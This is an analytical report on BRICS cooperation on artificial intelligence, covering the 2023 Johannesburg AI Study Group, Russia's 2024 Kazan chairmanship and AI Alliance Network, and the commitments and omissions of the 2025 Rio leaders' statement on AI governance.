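# BRICS cooperation on AI: the Johannesburg study group, the Kazan summit and the Rio statement

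## How BRICS works, and the AI study group announced in Johannesburg in 2023

BRICS is a group of eleven emerging economies whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate their positions on trade, finance, development and world politics. It is named after its first five members: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Artificial intelligence (AI) has come up at every summit since 2023, and in 2025 the leaders adopted a separate statement on how the world should govern it. Some observers see this work as a counterweight to the AI rules that Western governments have been writing. Whether they are right depends largely on what kind of organisation BRICS is and what has come of its announcements.

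### Members, chairmanship and consensus

Brazil, Russia, India and China began BRICS cooperation in 2006, and South Africa joined in 2011, according to Jiang's (2026) report from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*. (The Global South is the usual collective name for developing and emerging countries.) Jiang puts the members' combined population at about 3.8 billion, nearly half the world's, and their combined output at 29.2 trillion dollars, about 28 percent of the world total.

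Most of BRICS's membership growth dates from the Johannesburg summit of August 2023. In the *Johannesburg II Declaration* (2023), the five BRICS leaders invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to join from 1 January 2024. Argentina declined under a new government. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the Emirates joined on that date, and Indonesia followed on 6 January 2025.

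Saudi Arabia's membership is uncertain. Jiang counts it as a full member from January 2024. BRICS uses a figure of eleven members, which is only correct if Saudi Arabia is included, and the Brazilian hosts of 2025 gave the same count in BRICS Brasil's *Brasil leads final BRICS coordination on connectivity, space and environmental sustainability*. During 2024, however, Saudi Arabia left open whether it had accepted membership. BRICS's *Moscow STI Declaration 2024* (2024) lists nine countries as participants in that September's meeting of science ministers, and Saudi Arabia is not among them. Its absence from one meeting is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the uncertainty.

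BRICS also has partner countries, which rank below full members. In July 2025 BRICS leaders listed ten: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam (BRICS, 2025). Partners attend meetings and may endorse texts, but have no say in adopting them.

The BRICS chairmanship rotates every year. South Africa held it in 2023, Russia in 2024, Brazil in 2025 and India in 2026, and China is due to take over in 2027. The chair hosts the summit, picks the themes and steers the drafting. This role matters more in BRICS than it would elsewhere because there is no permanent secretariat to carry a project from one year into the next. BRICS also has no founding treaty, and its working methods rest on terms of reference that the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, revised in 2021 (BRICS, 2022).

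BRICS makes decisions by consensus, so any one member can keep a sentence out of a text. A summit produces a leaders' declaration, a political document that creates no legal duties and has no court, committee or penalty to enforce it. The main exception to this lack of legal force is the New Development Bank, which the five original members founded by a separate treaty, but it lends money rather than making rules. Below the leaders, ministers meet by subject. The communications ministers mostly handle AI, and they adopt their own declaration each year, also by consensus.

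### What "Western-led" meant in 2023

"Western-led AI governance" referred to three efforts that year. In May the G7, a club of rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which by October had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, a binding law that sorts uses of AI by risk and applies to foreign companies selling into the EU. In November Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models. Jiang, like many Chinese scholars, complains that the United States and Europe turn their own rules into international ones while seldom addressing what poorer countries ask for, such as help in building digital capacity. The G7 process and the EU law fit that description better than Bletchley does. China,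 India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which make up more than half of today's BRICS membership, all signed the Bletchley declaration.

### The announcement

On 23 August 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the other BRICS leaders in Johannesburg that the members "have agreed" to launch an AI Study Group "at an early date" (Xi, 2023, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). The group would sit under the BRICS Institute of Future Networks (BIFN), a body for telecommunications and digital research. Xi added that the members needed to fend off risks jointly and develop governance frameworks and standards "with broad-based consensus" to make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable.

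He put all this under political and security cooperation, alongside the foreign ministers' meetings and the handling of international crises, although a telecommunications institute would more naturally belong under the digital economy. Later in the speech he objected to exclusive groups "packaging their own rules as international norms". He was speaking about global governance in general and named no group, though the remark could easily be read as referring to the G7.

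By Xi's wording, the members had agreed only on the study group; he said "we need to" develop the frameworks and standards. News coverage blurred this distinction the same day. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi says BRICS countries agree to launch AI study group* (2023) that the countries had also agreed to develop governance frameworks. In South Africa, Moyo (2023) quoted Xi accurately, but the headline, *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence*, presented his appeal as a commitment by the whole group.

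The leaders' declaration of the same date does not mention the AI Study Group, the BIFN or artificial intelligence in any of its 94 paragraphs. The leaders did welcome working groups on the digital economy, nuclear medicine and sports, and they devoted two paragraphs to security in the use of information technology.

This suggests that China was the member that wanted the group noticed. It is weaker evidence that anyone else opposed it. South Africa, which chaired the drafting, had put three priorities to the communications ministers earlier that month. *Minister Mondli Gungubele delivers opening address at BRICS Ministers of Communication meeting* (South African Government, 2023) lists them: digital inclusion, "transformative technologies" and the governance and safety of the internet. None mentions AI by name. The officials also intended the ministers' declaration to feed into the summit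 text. The other four governments may have considered a technical study group a matter for ministers rather than leaders, but even then, only Xi thought it worth raising at the leaders' level.

### Where the idea came from

China chaired BRICS in 2022, and the Beijing Declaration that June included a passage on AI. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024), a China Daily article, summarises it as calling on members to address AI's risks and ethical dilemmas together, share best practices and develop a common governance approach for its ethical and responsible use. Indian Bureaucracy's *Devusinh Chauhan chairs 7th Meeting of BRICS Communications Ministers* reported that the communications ministers, meeting in 2021 under India's chairmanship, had already expressed concern about AI's risks and "ethical dilemmas" and encouraged members to deal with them jointly.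 The Beijing Declaration added the call for a common approach to governance. The topic was absent from the leaders' declaration a year later, under another chair.

Jiang traces the study group's mandate to the declarations of the communications ministers' sixth and seventh meetings, in 2020 and 2021, under Russian and then Indian chairmanship. The mandate had therefore existed for two or three years when Xi promised the group's early launch. It covers joint research on key AI technologies, algorithms, standards and applications, which is narrower than what Xi described in his speech. It includes standards, as his appeal did, but not governance frameworks.

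### What became of the group

When the BRICS communications ministers designed the BIFN in 2018, they gave it a Council of their own representatives, which decides its terms of reference and programme of work. Each member chooses how far to take part, and either designates an existing national institution as its branch or sets up a new one. The ministers also planned a secretariat in one member country, on terms the Council would settle later.

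"Early" turned out to mean something closer to two years. On 27 September 2024, thirteen months after Xi's speech, the communications ministers of BRICS (2024) met at Innopolis in Russia. In one paragraph of their declaration they referred to the "established" AI Study Group. In another, near the end, they recalled a decision to create four study groups (on AI, next-generation communications, the internet in industry, and electromagnetic radiation), noted that the terms of reference were still in draft, and encouraged the groups to "start work immediately". They also encouraged all members to nominate national branches for the BIFN. The second paragraph is the more informative. A group that exists by decision but has no terms of reference and has not started work is established only on paper, and the China Daily article of the following month, which had the group set up in 2023 and already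 strengthening collaboration, was premature. (The leaders gave the BIFN their support at Kazan that October.)

At their next meeting, in Brasília on 2 June 2025, the communications ministers of BRICS (2025) welcomed the BIFN Council's adoption of terms of reference for the study groups and the nomination of chairs and vice-chairs. They did not name the people or their countries. The latest reported activity was in August 2026, when officials met in the Indian city of Pune and the BIFN Council reviewed updates from all four groups, according to Outlook Business' *AI, digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026). The AI Study Group was therefore still active three years after it was announced in Johannesburg.

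No report, standard or recommendation from the study group has come to light, nor have the text of its terms of reference, a list of its members or a record of its own meetings. It may have working papers that circulate only among governments, but the group's obscurity even among specialists suggests that any such papers have had little effect. Jiang (2026) surveyed the field that May in *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, without mentioning the group. The brief recommended that BRICS establish an "AI Strategic Dialogue Committee" for regular exchanges on governance principles, standards and data flows, which are close to the tasks Xi had set in Johannesburg. Jiang knows the study group exists, since the Fudan report of two months later mentions it in one sentence.

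Other BRICS technology plans have fared worse. An undersea cable that would have bypassed the United States and Europe was never built, according to World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*.

### The bodies China built alongside it

While the study group waited for its terms of reference, China set up institutions that did not need anyone else's consent. It launched the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center on 19 July 2024 and inaugurated it in Shanghai on 3 January 2025. According to Jiang, at the ceremony the Center opened a platform for matching companies with partners, transferring technology and training staff. Jiang describes the Center as a Chinese initiative in both publications.

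In their Innopolis declaration, the communications ministers "note" China's initiative and its invitation to interested parties to join. In diplomatic drafting, to "note" an initiative is to acknowledge it, which commits the signatories to less than "welcome" or "support", verbs the ministers used elsewhere in the declaration. The Center is therefore a Chinese body with BRICS in its name, open to participants from other members. The ministers also "note" a Russian proposal for an AI alliance.

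On 27 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Center gained an enterprise committee and the organisers launched a BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) quoted two officials, both from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. They presented a guidance framework for AI companies expanding abroad and a database of AI policies, tax rules and trade zones in more than thirty countries and regions. These are export services and may be useful. The article mentions no decision by BRICS ministers to set up the network and no founding role for another government.

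Within the BIFN, it is harder to separate BRICS work from national work. The institute is a BRICS body and answers to a Council on which the members sit, but its branches are national, and the Chinese one is by far the most visible. At a United Nations AI summit in 2025, the Chinese branch ran a workshop moderated by a CAICT engineer. It showed its own work on drones and motion capture, and Chinese companies demonstrated a pet robot and an in-car assistant. *Global AI convergence in action*, AI for Good's account of the workshop, does not mention the AI Study Group. The branch's people are also not always identified as belonging to a branch. A list of candidates for posts at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the affiliation of one nominee of China's industry ministry only as the "BRICS Institute of Future Networks".

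The innovation centre in the Chinese port of Xiamen belongs to the BRICS Partnership on New Industrial Revolution, a programme for industrial cooperation, but a Xiamen city office runs it. The leaders mentioned the centre with approval in the Johannesburg declaration, but did not do the same for the AI Study Group. In September 2024 the centre ran a twenty-day course on AI technology and governance for thirty people from sixteen countries, with classes in Xiamen, Hefei and Beijing and visits to Chinese companies. One participant, Dipuo Mazibuko of South Africa's communications department, told Asia News Network that learning about Chinese standards and research policies could help her country improve its own governance. The study group has yet to show as much concrete activity as this small course, which had a date, a curriculum and named participants.

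## Russia's 2024 chairmanship, the Kazan summit and the AI Alliance Network

Russia chaired BRICS in 2024 and hosted the summit in Kazan, where on 23 October the leaders adopted a declaration with a passage on AI. On 11 December, President Vladimir Putin launched the AI Alliance Network in Moscow, at a conference run by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Governments agreed on the Kazan text, but the Network's members are associations and institutes, and no BRICS summit founded it. People often confuse the two, and some Russian media encouraged this. *Vladimir Putin announces start of BRICS Alliance's work on AI development* (2024), from the Moscow broadcaster TV BRICS, calls the Network the "BRICS Alliance".

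### What the leaders agreed at Kazan

The Kazan Declaration (BRICS, 2024) has two consecutive paragraphs on AI. The Johannesburg declaration had not mentioned it. One of the paragraphs encourages members to exchange policies and hold dialogues with a view to "an effective global governance framework, based on broad consensus", which is close to Xi's wording of the year before. The Kazan Declaration also lists malicious use, misinformation, leaks of private data, prejudice and discrimination as risks. A month earlier at Innopolis, the BRICS communications ministers had drawn up a longer list, which included three risks that the declaration omits: unemployment, the effects of AI's autonomy, and the "singularity", the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human control.

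In the other paragraph, the leaders supported an "important role" for the United Nations in global AI governance. They welcomed a Chinese-sponsored General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and looked forward to BRICS cooperation to help developing countries do so. They also encouraged consultations on AI, including through the AI Study Group. They did not mention the American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly had also adopted by consensus, in March 2024.

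The passage's main political point is that the leaders wanted global AI rules to come through the UN, and they did not propose a BRICS rulebook. The passage creates no new body and sets no deadline or budget.

Russia's influence as chair is clearer in a neighbouring sentence about the internet. Russia gave the Innopolis meeting the theme "Sovereignty vs Connectivity", and the ministers there called for cooperation to protect "national segments of the Internet", a phrase the leaders also used at Kazan. The phrase fits Russia's understanding of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to set its own rules for data, networks and AI within its territory.

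### What Russia proposed

Jiang says Russia made two more ambitious proposals at Kazan, a set of "AI Ethics Guidelines" and a "Global South Data Governance Framework", but cites no source for either.

The closest match on ethics in the official texts is the declaration that BRICS communications ministers adopted at Innopolis. The ministers "note" Russia's AI Code of Ethics and call its principles "recommendatory". The code Russia was presenting to its partners was a voluntary national document, first signed by Russian technology companies in 2021. The leaders did not include it in their AI passage at Kazan.

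The Kazan text is closer to Russia's proposal on data. According to Jiang, Russia wanted developing countries to have an equal voice in the rules for moving data across borders. At Kazan the leaders called for the design of "a fair and equitable global framework for data governance", which would cover how data is collected, stored, used and transferred, and would share the benefits with developing countries. Russia may well have drafted that sentence. But the leaders only asked for a framework to be designed, and they wanted a global one rather than one for BRICS alone. The members adopted neither of the proposals that Jiang describes.

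Russia's proposals to working groups were more modest. In a concept note for BRICS, *Utilizing AI for Trade and Investment in BRICS*, it addressed the contact group of trade officials, which it said had paid no special attention to AI's role in trade. It proposed a memorandum of understanding under which members might:

- exchange policies on regulation that helps start-ups and small firms;
- look together for uses of AI that would lower barriers to trade among them;
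- encourage public and private investment in AI research;
- help companies of all sizes to use AI, including in e-commerce.

The officials were to discuss the idea at their first meeting, collect elements for the text at the second and draft it by the third, after which the trade ministers would adopt it. The note is undated and the copy comes from a Brazilian government site, so Russia may have submitted it in 2025 rather than 2024. The leaders at Kazan welcomed a memorandum on carbon markets but mentioned none on AI. If the ministers had adopted the memorandum as Russia outlined it, the members would have promised each other little more than to talk and explore.

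### Who belongs to the AI Alliance Network

Associations from fourteen countries took part in the Network's first meeting, at Sberbank's headquarters, according to Capital Ethiopia's *Sber hosts first meeting of International AI Alliance* (2024). Seven were BRICS members at the time: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa. The other seven were Azerbaijan, Belarus, Chile, Cuba, Indonesia, Morocco and Serbia. Indonesia joined BRICS less than four weeks later. Two BRICS members, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, did not take part.

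None of these countries joined as a state. The AI Alliance Network's letter of intent for applicants describes it as an independent alliance of AI communities, research institutes, technology companies and similar bodies. An applicant signs the letter, is approved by the founding members, and then signs a declaration of accession. *AI Alliance Network*, a profile on a platform of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), calls it "an informal voluntary network" for exchanging views and expertise. The Network therefore binds no government, and the membership of an Indian or Brazilian association is poor evidence of its government's views.

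The Network has close ties to the Russian state. Its secretariat belongs to AI Alliance Russia, an association of large Russian companies. Alexander Vedyakhin, the second-in-command at state-controlled Sberbank, chairs the association's supervisory board, and Andrey Neznamov, who leads the association's international work, became the Network's secretary general. A Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, welcomed the delegates, and Russia's deputy negotiator for BRICS addressed them. Yet when Russia presented the plan for the Network to the communications ministers in September, they noted it only as a "platform for a private sector".

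Sberbank said the Network would facilitate joint research on technology and regulation and help members' AI products enter each other's markets, according to the Reuters report *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (Bryanski, 2024). Chernyshenko wanted datasets that reflect each country's culture, AI agents that would "spread our common values", a joint study of research priorities in 2025, and ways to choose and fund the best projects.

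At the same conference, Russia's sovereign wealth fund announced an alliance that is separate from the AI Alliance Network, despite the similar name. Global Village Space's *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance* put the new alliance's membership at more than twenty companies from six BRICS countries.

### Putin's words and the agencies' description

Bryanski began the report by writing that Russia was developing AI with BRICS partners and others "in a bid to challenge the dominance of the United States". An earlier version of the story, Free Malaysia Today's *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (2024), had much the same opening. In both, the phrase is the reporter's wording, not a quotation.

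Bryanski quotes Putin as saying that Russia must take part "on equal terms" in the race to create "strong" AI, a term close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Putin invited scientists "from all over the world" to join in, and was confident that the Network would significantly boost cooperation. His most assertive remarks that day were about Russia. TASS's *Russia should become world leader in adopting AI* quotes him as wanting the country to lead the world in using AI and to strengthen its defences with it.

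The agencies' reading is a fair guess at the motive, since a race on equal terms implies catching up with whoever is ahead, but it is misleading as a description of the Network. Bryanski also wrote that "Putin's move to ally with China" could change the dynamics of the AI race, but the Chinese participant was an association, and the Chinese government had promised nothing.

### Sanctions, chips and Russia's motive

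In its AI strategy, Russia expects the technology to add 11.2 trillion roubles (about 109 billion dollars) to national output in 2030, up from 0.2 trillion in 2023. Investment is to grow sevenfold to 850 billion roubles, and the share of workers with AI skills is to rise from 5 percent to 80 percent. In 2024, however, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind China, the United States, India and Brazil. Stanford University's AI vibrancy tool, which Bryanski also cites, ranked it 29th of 36.

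The main obstacle is hardware. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions led the major chipmakers to stop exporting to Russia, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which developers train and run large AI models. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, acknowledged in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Jiang reports that the state has since put billions of roubles into domestic projects and names two chips, the Tensorion-1 and the Elbrus-8C. The Elbrus-8C is not an encouraging example, because it is a general-purpose processor from the 2010s and was manufactured by a Taiwanese company.

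Sanctions have also cut Russian researchers off from colleagues abroad and, in Jiang's account, worsened the loss of skilled people. The Network cannot bring in GPUs, but it can give Russian scientists foreign co-authors and give Sberbank and Yandex, which dominate the home market, customers elsewhere. Russia has pursued the same interest at the UN. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI over Western objections, especially to its principles on the open exchange of technology, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Export controls give Russia an obvious reason to want open exchange accepted as a principle.

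### What the Network did in 2025 and 2026

The Network grew in its first year. At its second meeting, on 21 November 2025, it had 28 member organisations from 21 countries, including eleven new members from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025). A representative told Khaleej Times that the Network had also been negotiating with associations and universities in eight Arab countries, including the two absent BRICS members.

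Most of this information comes directly or indirectly from the organisers. For instance, the Jakarta Post's "Creative Desk" produced *The second AI Alliance Network Meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025), using pictures supplied by the conference. The membership figures are probably right, but the claims of milestones and major wins are less reliable.

The Network's one substantial product is AI Horizons, the study of research priorities that Chernyshenko had promised. More than 270 researchers from 36 countries contributed, through 21 strategy sessions and 32 expert interviews, and the Network published the results in Russian, English and Chinese. Some contributors came from EU countries (Italy, Spain and Portugal) despite the sanctions. Vedyakhin presented the study, which is a forecast, as a correction to the "dominant influence of Western academic communities"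 on AI forecasting. His wording is closer to the agencies' own language than to anything they quoted from Putin. Chernyshenko had also spoken of funding the most relevant studies, but a year later Arab News reported no grants or budget, nor any AI system that the members had built together.

In November 2025 Sberbank and UNIDO (2025) opened the BRICS+ AI Success Hub, an online collection of examples of AI in use that is separate from the Network. A year later it held about eighty cases from nearly thirty countries, according to *Sber Highlights the Role of International Cooperation in AI Development*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Russian newspaper report.

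The showpiece of Sberbank's November 2026 conference was a sale negotiated by two AI agents, one using Sberbank's GigaChat model and the other India's BharatGPT. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, reported for Xinhua that an agent acting for PhosAgro, a Russian fertiliser company, bought 100 tons of a reagent from an Indian supplier's agent for over 30 million rupees (about 323,000 dollars). The Network was meant to open this kind of market access, but the companies arranged the deal among themselves, and a single sale at a trade show is only a demonstration.

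Meanwhile, the Russian leadership has turned to other alliances. In May 2026 Putin announced another international initiative that would bring together businesses and scientists to develop AI (*Putin announces international AI alliance*, 2026). How it relates to the Network is unclear. In November Russia's government accepted the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body set up by China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Accepting it required a signed agreement, a government decree and formal notice to Beijing, none of which is required to join the Network.

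### What the Network can offer members without chips

Many members lack computing power more than anything else, and Russia has little to spare. Jiang writes that Russia sees BRICS as a channel for sharing domestically produced chips, but Russia is still struggling to replace foreign GPUs at home and is unlikely to export substitutes in quantity. It does have electricity, but this will help only if it also has processors. At the 2025 conference Putin presented nuclear energy as the basis for expanding the country's computing power, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, and in 2026 he called for new data centres and nuclear plants.

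Software is a more realistic offer. At its 2025 conference Sberbank announced that it was opening the code of its GigaChat and Kandinsky models, according to В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин предложил использовать конференцию AI Journey как международную площадку* (2026). A university in Ethiopia or Cuba could adapt an open model to its own language without paying to train one from scratch, the step that needs the most computing power. It would still need hardware to run the adapted model, and it could download open models from other countries without joining an alliance. The Network can add training, advice on regulation and introductions to customers, which are useful, particularly to small members, but do not reduce the shortage of chips.

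## The Rio statement of July 2025: what it says and what it binds anyone to do

Brazil took over the BRICS chairmanship in January 2025. On 6 July, in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders adopted a separate statement on AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (the Rio statement). It has 21 headed paragraphs, compared with two paragraphs on AI in the Kazan Declaration, and imposes no obligations. Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister and BRICS sherpa, later called it "a major achievement" and said BRICS had never produced such a document before, according to TASS's *BRICS countries actively working to harmonize their approaches to AI*.

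### How the statement came about

AI was one of the main themes of Brazil's chairmanship, which was a busy one. D'Auria (2025), in *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit, the Brazilian Chairmanship*, counts more than 200 meetings before the summit closed. Ministries other than communications also took up the subject. Labour ministers promised retraining and protection for workers whose jobs AI threatens, according to CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration*. At the summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against AI becoming "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

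The drafts are not public, so attributing clauses to particular members is mostly guesswork. One small clue is that the leaders changed some words when they summarised the statement in a paragraph of their main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). In the statement, AI can lead to a "more equitable" future, and global governance should address the needs of all countries, "especially" those of the Global South. The declaration replaces "more equitable" with "more prosperous" and "especially" with "including". It also adds "in accordance with sovereign laws" to the sentence on international collaboration and access. Some member probably wanted slightly weaker promises to poorer countries and slightly more protection for national law in the more widely read document.

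The members adopted the statement by consensus. Three of the ten partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed it, according to D'Auria. BABL AI's *BRICS Leaders Call for Global AI Governance Rooted in Sovereignty* wrongly lists two other partners, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, as members. It also reports a commitment to "regulatory alignment" that the leaders did not make.

Two ideas that members raised at the summit are not in the statement, which was presumably finished by then. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a BRICS centre for AI and new technologies, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted global standards for verifying where digital content comes from, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of BRICS countries put forward proposals to strengthen multilateralism*.

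### The United Nations and digital sovereignty

The leaders call the statement's contents "guidelines", which members should apply through "either domestic or applicable international frameworks". In practice each government decides what to apply and how. At the end of the text BRICS published, the leaders say they are open to revising the guidelines.

The opening part puts the UN at the centre of global AI governance and calls for avoiding fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". This is stronger language than at Kazan, where the leaders supported an "important role" for the UN. A poorer country has reason to favour this approach, since it has no seat in the G7 and few diplomats to send to a dozen competing forums, but has a vote in the General Assembly. The leaders also accept "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks. That leaves room for BRICS itself and for the World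 AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed outside the UN later that month.

The same part affirms every country's right to set AI rules within its jurisdiction, build its own research capacity and seek "technological autonomy". This wording suits all the members, though they mean different things by digital sovereignty.

It is in tension with a sentence in the next part, where the leaders stress "the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation". If eleven countries use their right to write eleven different AI laws, a company selling to all of them faces that fragmentation. The leaders' solution is "interoperable standards and protocols", which let the laws stay different but make a test or document from one country usable in another. A year later, a facilitator from the UN's intellectual property agency compared this to plug adapters, which let the same laptop run on different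 electrical systems (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* has the transcript).

Laws are harder to make compatible. At the same session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described an attempt to map AI rules onto one another. In the international standard he cited, "transparency" means that a model must be explainable, whereas in the EU's AI Act, he said, it means keeping logs and other evidence. Mapping the rules therefore requires comparing the individual requirements under each heading. A Japanese official said that Japan had begun doing this for the G7's code of conduct and the Southeast Asian framework, and had found far more in common than gaps. There is no known comparison of this kind for the BRICS members' own rules.

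### Markets, data and access

The leaders assert that all countries, whatever their level of development, have the right to develop and use AI. They call for cooperation to ease access to the technology and its "critical components", which probably means chips, although they mention neither chips nor export controls. On data, they refer to a "BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding" concluded in time for the summit. At Kazan they had only called for a global framework to be designed.

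The leaders worry that rich countries and large companies might use technical standards to keep others out. A standard can do this without mentioning nationality. For example, if a product needs a costly certificate, and the tests were designed around the systems of the firms that sent engineers to the committee, a start-up in Addis Ababa may never get to market. The leaders want governments and specialised UN agencies involved in writing standards, along with the usual standards organisations.

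They also encourage "open foundational models", which are general-purpose models that others can adapt, and open-source development, partly so that outside researchers can inspect and audit AI systems. They want the foundational models to use resources efficiently, which would suit members short of chips.

In the same part, however, the leaders call for protecting copyright against unauthorised use by AI, "allowing for fair remuneration mechanisms", and for transparency about what goes into and comes out of a model. These two aims conflict. A large company can buy licences for the books and songs it trains a model on. A university that plans to give its model away has no income to pay for them, and if it publishes a list of its training data, copyright holders will know whom to pursue. Exempting open models would solve the university's problem, but would leave authors unpaid and also benefit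 the large Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The leaders ask for "a balance" but do not say where it lies. In the Rio declaration they support payment "while respecting the needs and priorities of developing countries", which a government could cite in favour of an exemption.

### Development, work and education

The part on equity and sustainable development is the least contentious. The leaders note that AI is of little use without decent infrastructure and internet access, and suggest that multilateral development banks should help. They want AI developers to limit energy and water use, emissions and electronic waste. They expect AI to create some jobs and destroy others, and call it "imperative" to safeguard workers' rights. The paragraph on education is more unusual for a summit text because the leaders worry that people who rely too much on AI may become worse at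 thinking and deciding for themselves.

### Ethics, safety and AGI

The leaders draw mainly on existing work for their position on ethics, especially the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. They want training data that covers more languages and cultures, tools that flag disinformation, and independent audits for bias. They promise to prioritise human supervision, with "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", but do not specify which decisions a person must make or be able to reverse. The paragraph on safety mentions "immediate and long-term risks", and all its examples are of misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks.

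In the paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the leaders call for ethical research and responsible deployment, aimed at faster growth in developing countries. They warn that AGI in the hands of "a few actors" could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They do not mention the possibility of people losing control of it, although their communications ministers had listed the "singularity" as a risk ten months earlier.

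China's position makes the worry about concentration harder to act on. In 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If only a few actors control AGI, some of them may well be Chinese. Buying from a fellow member would leave Brazil or Ethiopia no less dependent, and the leaders propose nothing to limit concentration inside or outside BRICS.

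In the final paragraph, the members say they "will seek to adopt a common, proactive position" and step up efforts to get two planned UN bodies working: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would meet, and an international scientific panel. They will also "coordinate efforts" to promote their approach in international forums. These are the statement's most concrete promises, and readers can check whether the members kept them.

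### What complying with the audit clause would involve

Most of the other provisions are much harder to check. The leaders write that "we need" tools to find and reduce bias and to "ensure independent audit mechanisms" that safeguard fairness. Suppose banks in Ethiopia use AI to decide on small loans, and the Ethiopian government wants to comply.

The government would first have to decide whether the clause covers banks at all, or only systems the state itself runs. It would then need auditors, and would have to decide whether an auditor the bank chooses and pays is independent. The auditors would need a definition of bias. They could compare the shares of women and men who get loans, or the shares of creditworthy women and men whom the model wrongly refuses. Where the groups differ in income or credit history, a model that does well on one measure will often do badly on the other. Finally,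 the government would have to decide whether a bank that fails faces a fine, an order to fix the model, a published report or nothing.

The statement answers none of these questions and sets no date, so Ethiopia could begin in 2026 or in 2040. No one would check whether members complied. A full international organisation might have inspectors, but Ryabkov said in TASS's *BRICS has no plans to become full-fledged international organization* that turning BRICS into one is not on the agenda. The nearest thing to a check comes from academics in Moscow who score how well members keep their summit promises. *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025) does this for the seven months after Kazan. This is outside monitoring with no official standing, and the academics would have to decide for themselves what counts as compliance with the audit clause.

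Binding law can also be delayed. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report. But a company in Europe still knows what it will have to do and when.

### What the leaders left out

The statement excludes military AI, specifying that its guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military use. The exclusion probably made agreement easier among members that include Russia, China, India and Iran. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion.

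The other gaps concern the most capable systems, often called frontier models. The statement sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability above which a developer must take extra precautions. It also does not call for testing before release or for companies to report serious incidents. These matters may seem remote to most members, since they have no frontier developers to regulate. China does have such developers, and thresholds or compulsory tests would have applied mainly to its companies.

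The statement also pledges no money. The leaders want to remove financial barriers to AI research in poorer countries, but they do not mention their own New Development Bank. The lack of funding matters more to the countries that BRICS hopes to speak for than the lack of frontier testing does. The South Centre, a Geneva organisation of developing countries, makes the general point in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that governments' commitments need financing and measurable progress.

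A defender of the statement could fairly reply that these criticisms judge it as a regulation, which it was never going to be. It was a first text on AI governance among eleven governments with very different political systems and levels of technology, any of which could have blocked it. The leaders wrote that its purpose is "to support a constructive debate". Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, explained that the guidelines would shape a common stance in international forums, especially in talks with the rich countries that lead in AI. On that view, the statement should be judged by what the members did at the UN, not by whether it set deadlines or audit rules.

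### What the members did next

The first opportunity came on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution setting up the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the large coalition of developing countries, and Denmark for the EU. It mentions no speaker for BRICS.

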